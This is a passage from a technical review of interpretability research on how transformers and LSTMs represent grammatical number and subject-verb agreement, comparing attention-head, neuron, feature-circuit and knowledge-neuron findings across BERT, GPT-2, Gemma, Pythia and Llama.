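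### One direction for singular and plural

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then applied principal component analysis to the outputs of head 7. The first component is the direction along which these outputs vary most. Sentences with singular subjects separated clearly from those with plural subjects along this direction, both in English and in a Spanish dataset that the researchers built in the same style.

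They tested whether this direction affects the verb by changing the head's output at the last token:

new output = old output ± α · PC1

PC1 is the first principal component, scaled to length 1. The researchers chose α on a separate set of sentences. In Spanish sentences, adding the PC1 taken from the English data switched the preferred verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the opposite. Other likely continuations mostly stayed the same. In one example, "son" and "eran" replaced "es" and "era" among the ten most likely next tokens, while "de", "en" and "y" remained.

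The two languages share only part of the circuit. In Spanish, the top-layer MLP contributes notably more. It contains a neuron that is active only with plural subjects and raises the scores of plural verbs in several languages other than English. The head therefore supplies a number signal that doesn't depend on the language, but some of the neurons that respond to it are language-specific.

Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B gave similar results. The most important head was head 6 of layer 22 in Gemma 7B and head 3 of layer 19 in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the English direction weakened the preference for the right Spanish verb but completely reversed it only for plural subjects. As Ferrando and Costa-jussà acknowledge, all three models belong to the Gemma families, and results from two languages can't show that the signal is universal. English and Spanish are also fairly closely related.

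### Where BERT encodes number, layer by layer

The idea that models represent number along a few directions predates the work on Gemma. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) removed number from the internal vectors of BERT, a 12-layer model, and checked whether BERT still chose the right verb to fill a blank.

They trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural, then deleted the direction θ that the probe had used by multiplying each vector by

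P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could recover the number. That took between 17 and 70 of the 768 directions at the subject, depending on the layer. On sentences from Wikipedia, BERT's accuracy then fell by the following amounts:

| Layer | Number removed at the subject | Number removed at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 29 points | 0 points |
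| 6 | 22 points | 1 point |
| 7 | 9 points | 0 points |
| 8 | 4 points | 0 points |
| 9 | 0 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 0 points | 29 points |
| 11 | 0 points | 33 points |
| 12 | 0 points | 23 points |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect above layer 0, so BERT was using the directions that the probes found. As in GPT-2, the architecture determines the values at the ends of the table, but it does not determine where the effect changes over, which in BERT is between layers 6 and 10.

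Lasri and colleagues also found that the model encodes number along different directions in nouns and verbs. Deleting the noun directions at the verb, or the verb directions at the noun, did little harm. Something must therefore translate one encoding into the other. An attention head could do this without an MLP, because the matrices it applies to the vectors it copies can turn a noun direction into a verb direction.

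Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to reverse the number instead of deleting it. They used the same kind of probes to find k directions b₁, …, b_k and changed a vector h to

h − α (λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k)

where λⱼ is the size of h along bⱼ. With α = 1 this deletes the number, and with α = 2 it produces a mirror image that should encode the opposite one. In sentences such as "The author that the teacher admires is happy", BERT originally chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. After the researchers changed the vectors at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time.

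Deletion can only push accuracy towards chance, so a reversal is stronger evidence that BERT uses these directions to represent number. Hao and Linzen say that the linear encoding fully determines the choice of verb, whereas earlier studies, including Finlayson and colleagues', found weaker effects. But their main results use k = 8 and α = 5, which turns each λ into −4λ. Ordinary sentences may never produce values so far in the opposite direction. Smaller values of α had weaker effects, though the overall pattern was the same.

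The side effects were small. Applying the intervention to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting them, but changing eight random directions in the same way raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8 on average. Hao and Linzen found similar results in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

### Does number travel directly or through other words?

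An attention head at the last token could read the number directly from the subject, or from a word in between that already encodes it. Lasri and colleagues separated these routes by blocking attention over ranges of layers. When they blocked attention from the verb to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When they blocked attention from every token to the subject, it fell by up to about 40 points, with the largest effect over layers 2 to 8. They conclude that most of the information reaches the verb through other tokens. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect, so the transfer doesn't depend on any one layer.

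Hao and Linzen's results suggest that the route depends on the sentence. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", both "author" and "admires" show that the subject is singular, while in "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" does. When only the subject showed the number, reversing the number in BERT's representation of the subject, at any layer from 0 to 6, brought accuracy close to zero. When the extra verb also showed it, reversing the number at the subject had no effect, even if it was reversed at that verb too. BERT must have copied the number to other positions in those sentences.

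This explains a puzzling row in Lasri and colleagues' table. In layer 8, removing number from the subject lowers accuracy by 4 points and removing it from the verb has no effect, although BERT needs the information in later layers to choose correctly. Other words probably hold copies of it by this point. In the same layer, Hao and Linzen reversed the number of most verbs by changing all positions, but changing only the subject left accuracy at 57.5%. The two studies agree less well on sentences without a second cue, where Hao and Linzen found that the subject's vector controlled the verb through layer 6. Other words may have held early copies there too, but the large value of α may have overwhelmed them.

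Left-to-right models also use intermediate words, so this is not peculiar to masked models like BERT, which can gather information from words on both sides. In Gemma 2B, head 7 of layer 13 attends broadly over the preceding words, while head 4 of layer 17 focuses on the subject noun. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) that the main head in Pythia-1B reads number from both the subject noun and the preposition after it. In "The key to the cabinet", replacing only what the head reads at "key" had about twice the effect of replacing only what it reads at "to", and replacing what it reads at "cabinet" had very little effect.

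A copy of the subject's number at the preposition or at "that" could help a model deal with attractors. After "The key to the cabinets", a head that looked for the nearest noun would find "cabinets". In a left-to-right model, a head that reads a copy made at "to" avoids this problem because "cabinets" had not yet appeared when the copy was made. None of these experiments tests whether this is why the copies exist.

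### Do other model families have such a head?

Yao and colleagues provide the closest replication outside Gemma. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of eight heads, and ten training runs of Pythia-410M. Their test sentences have a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. They score each head on sufficiency and necessity. To measure sufficiency, they replace the head's output with its output on a second sentence and calculate how far the log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities moves towards its value for that sentence, as a share of the full distance. To measure necessity, they replace the head's output with its average and calculate how much of the model's preference for the right verb disappears.

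In Pythia-1B, one head, by coincidence also head 7 of layer 13, reached 68% sufficiency and 67% necessity. On average, replacing its output at the last token was enough to make the model prefer the wrong verb. No other head scored above about 14%. In the ten runs of Pythia-410M, the leading head in each run scored between 32% and 88% on the lower of the two measures. These heads were on average 83% of the way up the model, a similar relative depth to the head in Pythia-1B.

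Yao and colleagues also tested the claim of a single direction more strictly than principal component analysis can. They used distributed alignment search, the method from CausalGym that trains a direction to control the output, on the 256-dimensional output of the main head:

| Part of the head's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| One trained direction | 71% | 71% |
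| The other 255 dimensions | −5% | −3% |

Almost all of the head's influence on agreement passes through one direction, and the rest of its output pushes slightly toward the wrong verb. Trained directions can create effects that the model doesn't normally have, but the test of the other 255 dimensions checks for this. If the head also carried number in those dimensions, replacing them should have changed the verb.

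Which attention head carries number from subject to verb seems to be partly accidental. Early in the training of Pythia-1B, after the model had learned agreement, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the number information. By step 18,000 of 143,000, the head in layer 13 was carrying more than they were. The head that carried the most also changed in six of the ten runs of Pythia-410M.

Evidence from other model families is broader but less specific. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched the output of every attention head in models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using 29 languages. Their prompts asked for a conjugation directly, with "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense:" followed by a pronoun. The model had to supply the last token of the verb form, which carries the ending.

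For each language, the researchers mapped how much each attention head restored the right ending, and compared the maps. Languages in which verbs agree with their subjects had similar maps within the same model, and the heads that two languages shared also attended to similar parts of the prompt. English resembled these languages more closely in the third person singular, the form in which its verbs take an ending. Attention heads therefore matter for agreement in all five families. But the similarity is not evidence of a single decisive head, because two languages could have similar maps whether one head contributed or twenty did. The prompts are also unlike ordinary sentences, and the study kept only those the models answered correctly.

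In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Pythia-70M that mark a noun as plural or prepare a plural verb. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model produce a singular verb, and adding them to a singular subject did the reverse. Features for "singular" had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plural nouns and leaves singular nouns unmarked, and they report similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

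The neurons that Yao and colleagues found at the subject in Pythia-1B fit this account, because they are active on plural nouns and nearly inactive on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns. At the last token, however, some neurons respond to singular subjects and others to plural ones. The asymmetry therefore seems to be limited to the subject position.

### Why did the 2021 study find no such head?

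Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent trend when they swapped attention heads between singular and plural sentences in GPT-2 Small. Their study differs from the work on Gemma and Pythia in the model, what they replaced, how they measured the effect, and possibly the token position.

The most likely reason is that they replaced less of each attention head. If they followed the method of the earlier gender study, they swapped only a head's attention weights, so they would have missed any head that weights the tokens the same way for singular and plural subjects. The studies of Gemma and Pythia replaced the head's whole output, including what it copies from each token.

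There is some direct evidence that attention weights in GPT-2 change little when the subject goes from singular to plural. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes a group of heads that spread their attention over all earlier words, with only minor shifts when the subject's number changes. The paper presents this as a partial analysis based on inspecting attention maps, so it doesn't settle the matter for every head.

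The choice of measure can't explain the null result. Finlayson and colleagues used ratio changes, which make large effects look larger. In Pythia-1B, replacing the output of the main head moves the average log ratio of the two verbs from 3.48 to −1.25. This multiplies the ratio of the wrong verb to the right one by about 113, giving an indirect effect of about 112 on the 2021 scale, which would have been hard to miss.

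The results could depend on where the researchers intervened. A head that carries number from the subject to the verb adds it at the last token, so a patch at the subject would miss it. Their experiments on single units seem to have patched the subject, but their experiments on heads may not have.

Differences between models are harder to rule out. Size alone is not a good explanation, because Pythia-410M has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-2 Medium, and all ten runs had a leading head with a substantial effect. But two other studies suggest that GPT-2 carries the same information by several routes. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) searched the blocks of GPT-2 models for small sets of weights that compute the subject's number. Disabling any one set did little damage to agreement, and the paper suggests that several blocks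 may compute number redundantly.

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) disrupted heads that specialise in grammatical relations, such as those that attend from a verb to its subject. This affected the model's grammatical predictions more than disrupting random heads did, but on only one of two measures. The paper concludes that syntactic information remains available through other paths.

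Neither result rules out a dominant head in GPT-2. Gemma's main head attends broadly, so the head that matters most need not be one that attends neatly from verb to subject. Patching the output of each GPT-2 Small head at the last token, using the sentences from 2021, would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

### How does this compare with recalling a fact?

In Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, early MLPs add attributes to the subject's vector, the relation moves to the last token, and attention there extracts the right attribute. Agreement follows a similar route in Gemma and Pythia. Attention moves number information from the subject to the last token fairly late, in layer 13 of 18 in Gemma 2B. In causal tracing of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the effect of attention at the last token peaked in layer 32 of 48.

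Factual recall and agreement differ most in the role of the MLPs that follow attention. For facts, the output of an attention block often already pointed to the answer, far more often than the output of an MLP did. For agreement in Gemma 2B, the main head supplies a general signal for singular or plural, and the MLPs make most of the direct contribution to the choice between "has" and "have". This division makes sense because one number signal can serve every verb, but each verb has its own two forms. However, the two studies used different models and measured direct contributions in different ways.

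The MLPs at the subject may also contribute less to agreement than to factual recall. A model has to learn both that "keys" is plural and that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but it can store the number of "keys" in the word's initial vector. BERT apparently does this, since deleting or reversing number in that vector, before any MLP has acted, disrupts agreement.

Evidence from Pythia-1B suggests a larger role for early MLPs. When Yao and colleagues replaced the lowest MLP's output at the subject with its average, the probability of the correct verb fell by more than half on a typical sentence. Doing the same in layer 5 made no difference. They suspect that the lowest MLP builds the number signal from the noun. But they didn't compare the probability of the correct verb with that of the wrong one, so the MLP may instead provide something the model needs to predict any verb.

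## How few neurons are enough to control agreement?

About 200 of the roughly 459,000 hidden MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are nearly enough to produce the right verb form, provided that attention keeps working. In an older type of network, changing five of 1,300 units reverses the choice of verb in most sentences. Both results suggest that few units control agreement, but the count depends heavily on what researchers treat as a unit. Even when a small set of units is enough to produce the right verb, other sets can matter too.

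### Two number units in an LSTM

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and, unlike a transformer, can't look back at earlier words, so any information it uses later has to fit in a fixed-size memory. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) took a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia text, with 650 units per layer, and set one unit at a time to zero. Each time, they measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

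Two units in the second layer stood out. Zeroing unit 776 seriously impaired agreement only with plural subjects, and zeroing unit 988 did so only with singular ones. The dashes mark losses of less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact network | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
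| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

When an attractor differed from the subject in number, losing one unit reduced the network's accuracy to roughly 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When the verb directly followed its subject, losing any single unit had little effect.

An LSTM unit can hold a value over several words because two gates control its memory:

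c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · u(t)

Here c(t) is the stored value after word t, and u(t) is the candidate new value at that word. The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1. To keep the subject's number across "near the cars", a unit has to store the new value at the subject, then hold f close to 1 and i close to 0 until the verb. Both number units behaved almost exactly like this. Lakretz and colleagues also found a third unit, 1150, that stays active from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply. Its connections to the two number units push their forget gates up and their input gates down, so they hold their value while it is active.

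The network also stores number in units that are overwritten by each new noun. Without the two number units, a classifier could still read the subject's number from the other units for a few words, but after another noun appeared, it found that noun's number instead. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these overwritten units. Zeroing all ten harmed agreement in the easy sentences more than zeroing ten random units did. The LSTM therefore relies on single units for hard sentences but has several redundant ones for easy sentences.

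### Reversing the verb with five units

Zeroing shows which units the network can't do without. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, instead looked for units in the same LSTM that can reverse the verb. They trained a mask m, a list of zeros and ones that selects units, together with a list b of replacement values:

new h = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

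The vector h contains the activations of all units, and ⊙ is again entry-by-entry multiplication. Training made the less likely verb form more probable while limiting the number of selected units. A penalty discouraged changes to the network's other predictions.

When the researchers intervened only at the subject, five units were enough to reverse the verb in 88.8% of cases. When they intervened at every word, an average of 3.3 units reversed it in 99.3%. They repeated the search several times, and it did not always select the same units:

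| Unit | Selected when changing every word | Selected when changing only the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 100% of runs | 100% of runs |
| 498 | 100% | 100% |
| 776 | 100% | Never |
| 630 | 56% | 100% |
| 988 | 44% | Never |
| 224 | 32% | Never |
| 93 | Never | 100% |
| 571 | Never | 60% |
| 357 | Never | 30% |

The network fails on singular subjects without unit 988, but more than half of the sets in the first column and all the sets in the second lack this unit. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units selected at the subject start a memory that other units then hold.

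The replacement values are another reason for caution. An LSTM unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, and the search set unit 776 to −1.00 to produce a singular verb. The unit may never reach that value in ordinary sentences. The experiment shows that changing a handful of units can override the model's choice of verb, but not that these units normally determine that choice.

### Counting features instead of neurons

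In transformers, researchers have often counted features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. An autoencoder of this kind rewrites an internal vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength in the current sentence, usually at or near zero. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features do not capture.

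In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of Pythia-70M's six layers. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the vector it reconstructed had coordinates. The reconstruction errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in these vectors.

They adapted four of Finlayson and colleagues' sentence structures: simple agreement, agreement within a relative clause, and agreement across a relative clause or a prepositional phrase. Measuring the indirect effect of every feature by patching would take a separate run for each one, so they estimated it from gradients, which show how sensitive the verb choice is to small changes in a feature:

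indirect effect ≈ (value in the other sentence − value in this sentence) × average gradient between the two values

The features and errors with the largest estimated effects form the circuit. To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values and measured the model's remaining preference for the right verb, m. They calculated two scores:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

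completeness = (m(everything except the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

"Nothing" means that every component under study takes its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 5 logits, and this preference falls to 1 logit when all the components are set to their averages. If the circuit alone prefers the right verb by 4.6 logits, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit prefers it by 1.4 logits, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

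Fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The researchers use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, not hidden MLP neurons.

The comparison somewhat favors the feature circuits over the coordinates, because a single error term is a whole vector and may contain a lot of information. Removing the residual stream errors from the feature circuits severely disrupted the model, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested circuits only from layer 2 up, since components in lower layers mostly respond to particular words. The counts therefore leave out part of the model's computation.

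To see what the features represent, they examined a smaller circuit for agreement across a relative clause, made up of 86 features and errors. Some features detect the subject's number at the subject. At the next word, others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. Attention then moves the number information to the last token, where other features favour singular or plural verbs. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features with this one. The account is easy to follow, but the circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the model's performance on these sentences depends on parts of the model outside the circuit.

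### About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used the same four structures to test whether circuits of hidden MLP neurons could be as small as circuits of features. For each structure, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose neurons and 40 others to test the circuit. They ranked all neurons by estimated effect and kept the top ones, varying how many they kept to test circuits of different sizes.

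A circuit of about 200 neurons, ranked with a method called RelP, had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four structures. It was about as sparse as a circuit of features from the MLP outputs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden neurons each, and a neuron is counted once for every token at which the circuit uses it. For "The secretaries near the cars", there are therefore about 2.3 million candidates, and 200 is less than 0.01% of them.

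The count depends on how the neurons are ranked. Integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues used, needed more neurons than RelP for the same result. It measures gradients at several values between the two sentences, which can be imprecise in a deep model. RelP calculates them once, in a simplified version of the model that holds the attention weights and some other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the current sentence. Both methods only choose the neurons, and the test always uses the original model, so RelP's smaller count reflects a better search rather than a difference in the model. An even better search might find a smaller circuit.

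A mechanism can be complex even if it involves few neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed connections between them, but they still needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

The sentences came from a few templates, so 200 neurons may not be enough for agreement in ordinary text. The scores also compare averages, so a circuit can score close to 1 even if it is too confident on some sentences and not confident enough on others. Although the paper describes the circuit as enough to control the model's behaviour, the test measures whether the model still prefers the right verb when the other neurons are set to their averages. It doesn't test whether changing the 200 neurons would reverse that preference, as De Cao and colleagues did in the LSTM.

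### Does the circuit work without attention?

A circuit of MLP neurons can't produce agreement on its own, at least when other words separate the subject from the verb. Arora and colleagues test such a circuit by setting the neurons outside it to their average activations while the rest of the model, including attention, continues to compute.

The circuits' high scores across the four structures confirm that attention was running. Without it, no MLP neuron at "cars" could distinguish "The secretary near the cars" from "The secretaries near the cars".

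This also changes what a faithfulness of 1 means. A faithfulness of 0 corresponds to the model with every MLP neuron fixed at its average but with word vectors and attention still working. The score excludes any preference for the right verb that this reduced model already has. The 200 neurons therefore account for nearly all of the contribution that changes in MLP activity make to agreement, which may be less than the model's entire ability. In Marks and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, attention outputs count as components, and the test replaces any that the circuit leaves out with their averages.

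### Where are the neurons?

For sentences with a prepositional phrase, Arora and colleagues list the highest-scoring neurons in a 500-neuron circuit, which they built with integrated gradients. Llama's layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Token in "The secretaries near the cars" | Layers of the listed neurons | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| secretaries | 12 to 25 | 0.151 |
| near | 15 to 19 | 0.056 |
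| cars | The five strongest are in 29 to 31 | 0.516 |

In Llama, neurons in the middle layers respond to the noun's number at the subject and the preposition, and neurons in the top layers affect the verb. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, responds to plural nouns in several languages. It appears in the circuit at both "secretaries" and "near", which suggests that Llama copies the number to the preposition, as Pythia-1B does. Neuron 10537 in layer 29 is active before forms of "be" in several languages. The top-layer neurons at "cars" are consistent with results from Gemma, where neuron 2069 and others in the upper layers turn a general number signal into scores for particular verbs.

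Some of the neurons don't seem related to grammar at first. An automatic description links positive values of neuron 725 in layer 19 to chemical production, but the neuron's negative values are associated with French third-person singular verbs such as "pourra" and "va". The neuron may serve several purposes, or the description may be poor. In either case, a strong effect on agreement doesn't show that a neuron is used only for agreement.

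In the same model, the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates are heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden neurons are spread more evenly across layers. This may partly explain why Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who selected output coordinates, found most of their agreement units in the final layers. A study that looks only at output coordinates could miss the middle-layer neurons that respond to the subject.

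### Why does the choice of unit matter so much?

Circuits of output coordinates in Llama were about 100 times larger than circuits of hidden neurons, even though each MLP has 3.5 times as many hidden neurons as output coordinates. This is probably because each hidden neuron writes to all 4,096 coordinates. If a neuron's contribution to the verb is spread evenly over them, keeping that neuron preserves the whole contribution, while keeping 41 of the coordinates preserves only 1% of it. The results from Llama, and similar ones from Gemma 2, suggest that agreement is closer to this case than to the opposite one, in which thousands of neurons contribute to a single coordinate.

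The counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare:

| Model | Unit | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | LSTM unit | 1 | Zeroing it reduces accuracy to about chance with some attractors |
| LSTM | LSTM unit | 5 | Replacing them at the subject reverses 88.8% of verbs |
| Pythia-70M | Feature or error term | Under 100 | Keeping them preserves most of the performance |
| Pythia-70M | Output coordinate | About 1,500 | Keeping them preserves half of the performance |
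| GPT-2 Medium | Output coordinate | About 4,500 | Patching them matches the total effect |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden MLP neuron | About 200 | Keeping them preserves nearly all of the MLPs' contribution |

Mueller and colleagues had to patch 17.5% of GPT-2 Medium's units for simple agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a modest loss of accuracy when they zeroed the top 1% of units. Both studies counted output coordinates, so their results don't rule out a small set of hidden neurons, although they seem to show that agreement is widely distributed. LSTM units are more like hidden neurons than output coordinates are, because LSTM gates act on each unit separately.

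The number can fall to one if we count directions instead of neurons. In Pythia-1B, a single trained direction carried nearly all of the main attention head's influence on agreement. But a count of one means less for directions than for neurons. The difference between any two vectors is a single direction, however many neurons produced it. For any one pair of sentences, then, one direction always accounts for the whole change. The Pythia-1B finding is informative because the same direction worked for many sentences. Counting hidden neurons is a stricter test because the model's architecture fixes them before anyone looks for agreement.

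### Are these the only neurons that matter?

One neuron can account for part of a simpler choice of word form, between "a" and "an", which requires a model to anticipate whether the next word starts with a vowel sound. GPT-2 Large gives "an" a probability of 64% after a prompt about picking an apple, but prefers "a" if a lemon replaces the apple. Researchers ran the lemon prompt and patched in the value that one hidden neuron, number 892 in layer 31, has in the apple prompt. This moved the difference between the logits of "an" and "a" halfway to its value for the apple prompt. Patching the layer's entire MLP moved it 49% of the way, so the layer's other neurons had no net effect.

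In a sample of about 10 million tokens, the model chose "an" more often the more active neuron 892 was, and almost always at the highest activations. The neuron's output weights also match the vector for "an" more closely than any other neuron's. However, patching it recovers only half of the difference, and several other neurons also have output weights that favour "an". Neuron 892 also depends on information from earlier layers. Patching showed that attention in layer 26 matters, probably because it brings information about the apple to the end of the prompt.

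For agreement in Llama, the completeness score gives some evidence about whether other neurons could take over. Suppose that two separate groups of neurons could each produce the right verb. Keeping only the first group would give a faithfulness of 1, but removing it would also leave completeness close to 1, because the second group would still produce the right verb. The circuits of about 200 neurons have completeness scores close to 0, so the remaining MLP neurons don't seem to contain an independent backup. The test wouldn't detect a backup in the attention heads, because attention is running even at the zero point.

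The score also doesn't show that the model needs each of the 200 neurons. If agreement depends on a chain of steps, removing every neuron for one step would break it, whatever the other neurons do. Some of the 200 may be interchangeable with neurons that ranked just below them, as some units in De Cao and colleagues' LSTM were. Repeating the search with different training sentences and ranking methods would show how many of the neurons appear in every circuit.

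## Do methods for locating and editing facts work on grammar?

The best-known methods for locating and editing facts also produce results on grammar. A search designed for facts finds a neuron in BERT for singular determiners and another for plural ones, and ROME can make GPT-2 XL write "The authors near the taxi drivers is". Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that models may handle facts and grammar with the same mechanism, and that what their MLPs store shouldn't be called "knowledge". The findings could also mean that MLPs store both facts and grammar. But the search examines only MLP neurons, so it would point to MLPs even if the model relied mostly on attention.

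### How the search for knowledge neurons works

The search comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 hidden MLP neurons each. They gave it prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored every neuron at the position of the blank:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on this prompt, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer, "Dublin", when the activation is set to a fraction α of w̄. P′ is the slope of P. The researchers approximate the integral in 20 steps.

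The formula looks more complicated than the quantity it measures. Adding up the slope between 0 and w̄ gives the total change in probability, so

Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0)

The score equals the drop in the right answer's probability when someone sets the neuron to zero, so it is an ablation effect. The two are exactly equal only if one neuron changes at a time. Dai and colleagues report a search time of 13.3 seconds per fact, which is too short for millions of separate runs, so they probably scaled many neurons together.

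The search has four steps:

1. Collect several prompts that express the same fact in different words.
2. Score every neuron on every prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep the neurons that pass this test on more than 70% of the prompts. Raise or lower the 70% in steps of five points until an average of two to five neurons remain.

Because of the last step, the small number of neurons partly reflects the search settings. This step is also meant to remove neurons that express syntactic or lexical information, on the assumption that these differ from prompt to prompt. Niu and colleagues later used this method to find grammar, although it was designed to filter out syntactic information.

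Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Facts with different relations shared almost none of these neurons. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The zeroing result is partly circular, because the search selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability. A test on new text from the web is more convincing. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and a masked "Dublin", but 0.019 on texts chosen because they mentioned the first part.

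The researchers also edited facts by changing the weights that carry these neurons' output to the residual stream. They subtracted the vector of the old answer and added eight times the vector of the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

### Two number neurons in BERT

Niu and colleagues ran this search on determiner-noun agreement, using BLiMP sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that horses" would be wrong. They placed each of 283 determiner-noun combinations in 1,000 different sentences, with a blank in place of the determiner. Since the combination stays the same while the rest of the sentence changes, the filter now keeps neurons related to agreement.

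For each determiner, the table shows the share of combinations with that determiner in which the search found each neuron. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Neuron | Layer | "this" | "that" | "these" | "those" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2096 | 10 | 93% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 1094 | 9 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2339 | 9 | 33% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| 2686 | 11 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

An appendix gives slightly different values for neuron 2096, 88% and 81%. The first two neurons follow grammatical number. Neuron 2339 instead appears with "this" and "these", which both point to something near, and neuron 2686 appears only with "that". The same search therefore finds both neurons for number and neurons that seem to reflect a word's meaning or a single word.

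Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of "these" and "those" and raised that of most singular determiners. It also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which weren't used in the search, so this result isn't circular in the way the factual one is. Words that go with both singular and plural nouns, such as "the" and "my", changed little. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect, though "single", "unique" and "sole" didn't follow the pattern.

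The plural neuron also affected the probability of "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but also grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron follows superficial patterns of word co-occurrence, but this doesn't follow, because a model that represents the next noun as plural should use this to predict every word that tends to precede plural nouns. Removing a genuine signal for number would therefore also make "scattered" less likely.

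### How often does the preferred determiner change?

Niu and colleagues report changes in probability as the difference between the old and new values, divided by the smaller of the two. A fall can therefore exceed 100%. A poster by Niu and colleagues gives the following averages, whose directions match the suppression of the plural neuron:

| Determiner | Reported change | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
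| this | +316% | Multiplied by 4.2 |
| these | −124% | Divided by 2.2 |
| that | +208% | Multiplied by 3.1 |
| those | −158% | Divided by 2.6 |

Together, these changes shift the ratio of "this" to "these" by a factor of about nine, and the ratio of "that" to "those" by a factor of about eight. This is a large effect for a single neuron, but the share of sentences in which BERT preferred the right determiner fell only from 100% to 94.8%. In three variants of the test, with irregular nouns or an adjective before the noun, it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

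The two results are compatible because BERT usually gives one form a much higher probability than the other. If "these" starts out 50 times as likely as "this", a ninefold reduction in that ratio still leaves "these" more than five times as likely.

Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron contains a lot of information about grammatical number but that the rest of the model determines the final output. They say editing facts has the same problem, and cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

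The results aren't directly comparable, because those edits were meant to install a new answer, whereas zeroing the plural neuron removes support for "those" without adding any for "that". A fairer test would set both number neurons to the values they take when the noun has the other grammatical number, which might reverse many more choices.

### Do grammar and facts look equally localised?

To compare the two kinds of information, Niu and colleagues counted the neurons that passed the original 70% threshold and recorded the threshold needed to get two to five neurons. They also measured how similar the scores were from one prompt to the next. For this they listed the scores of all neurons on each prompt, scaled each list to length 1, and combined the n lists into a matrix. If σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value,

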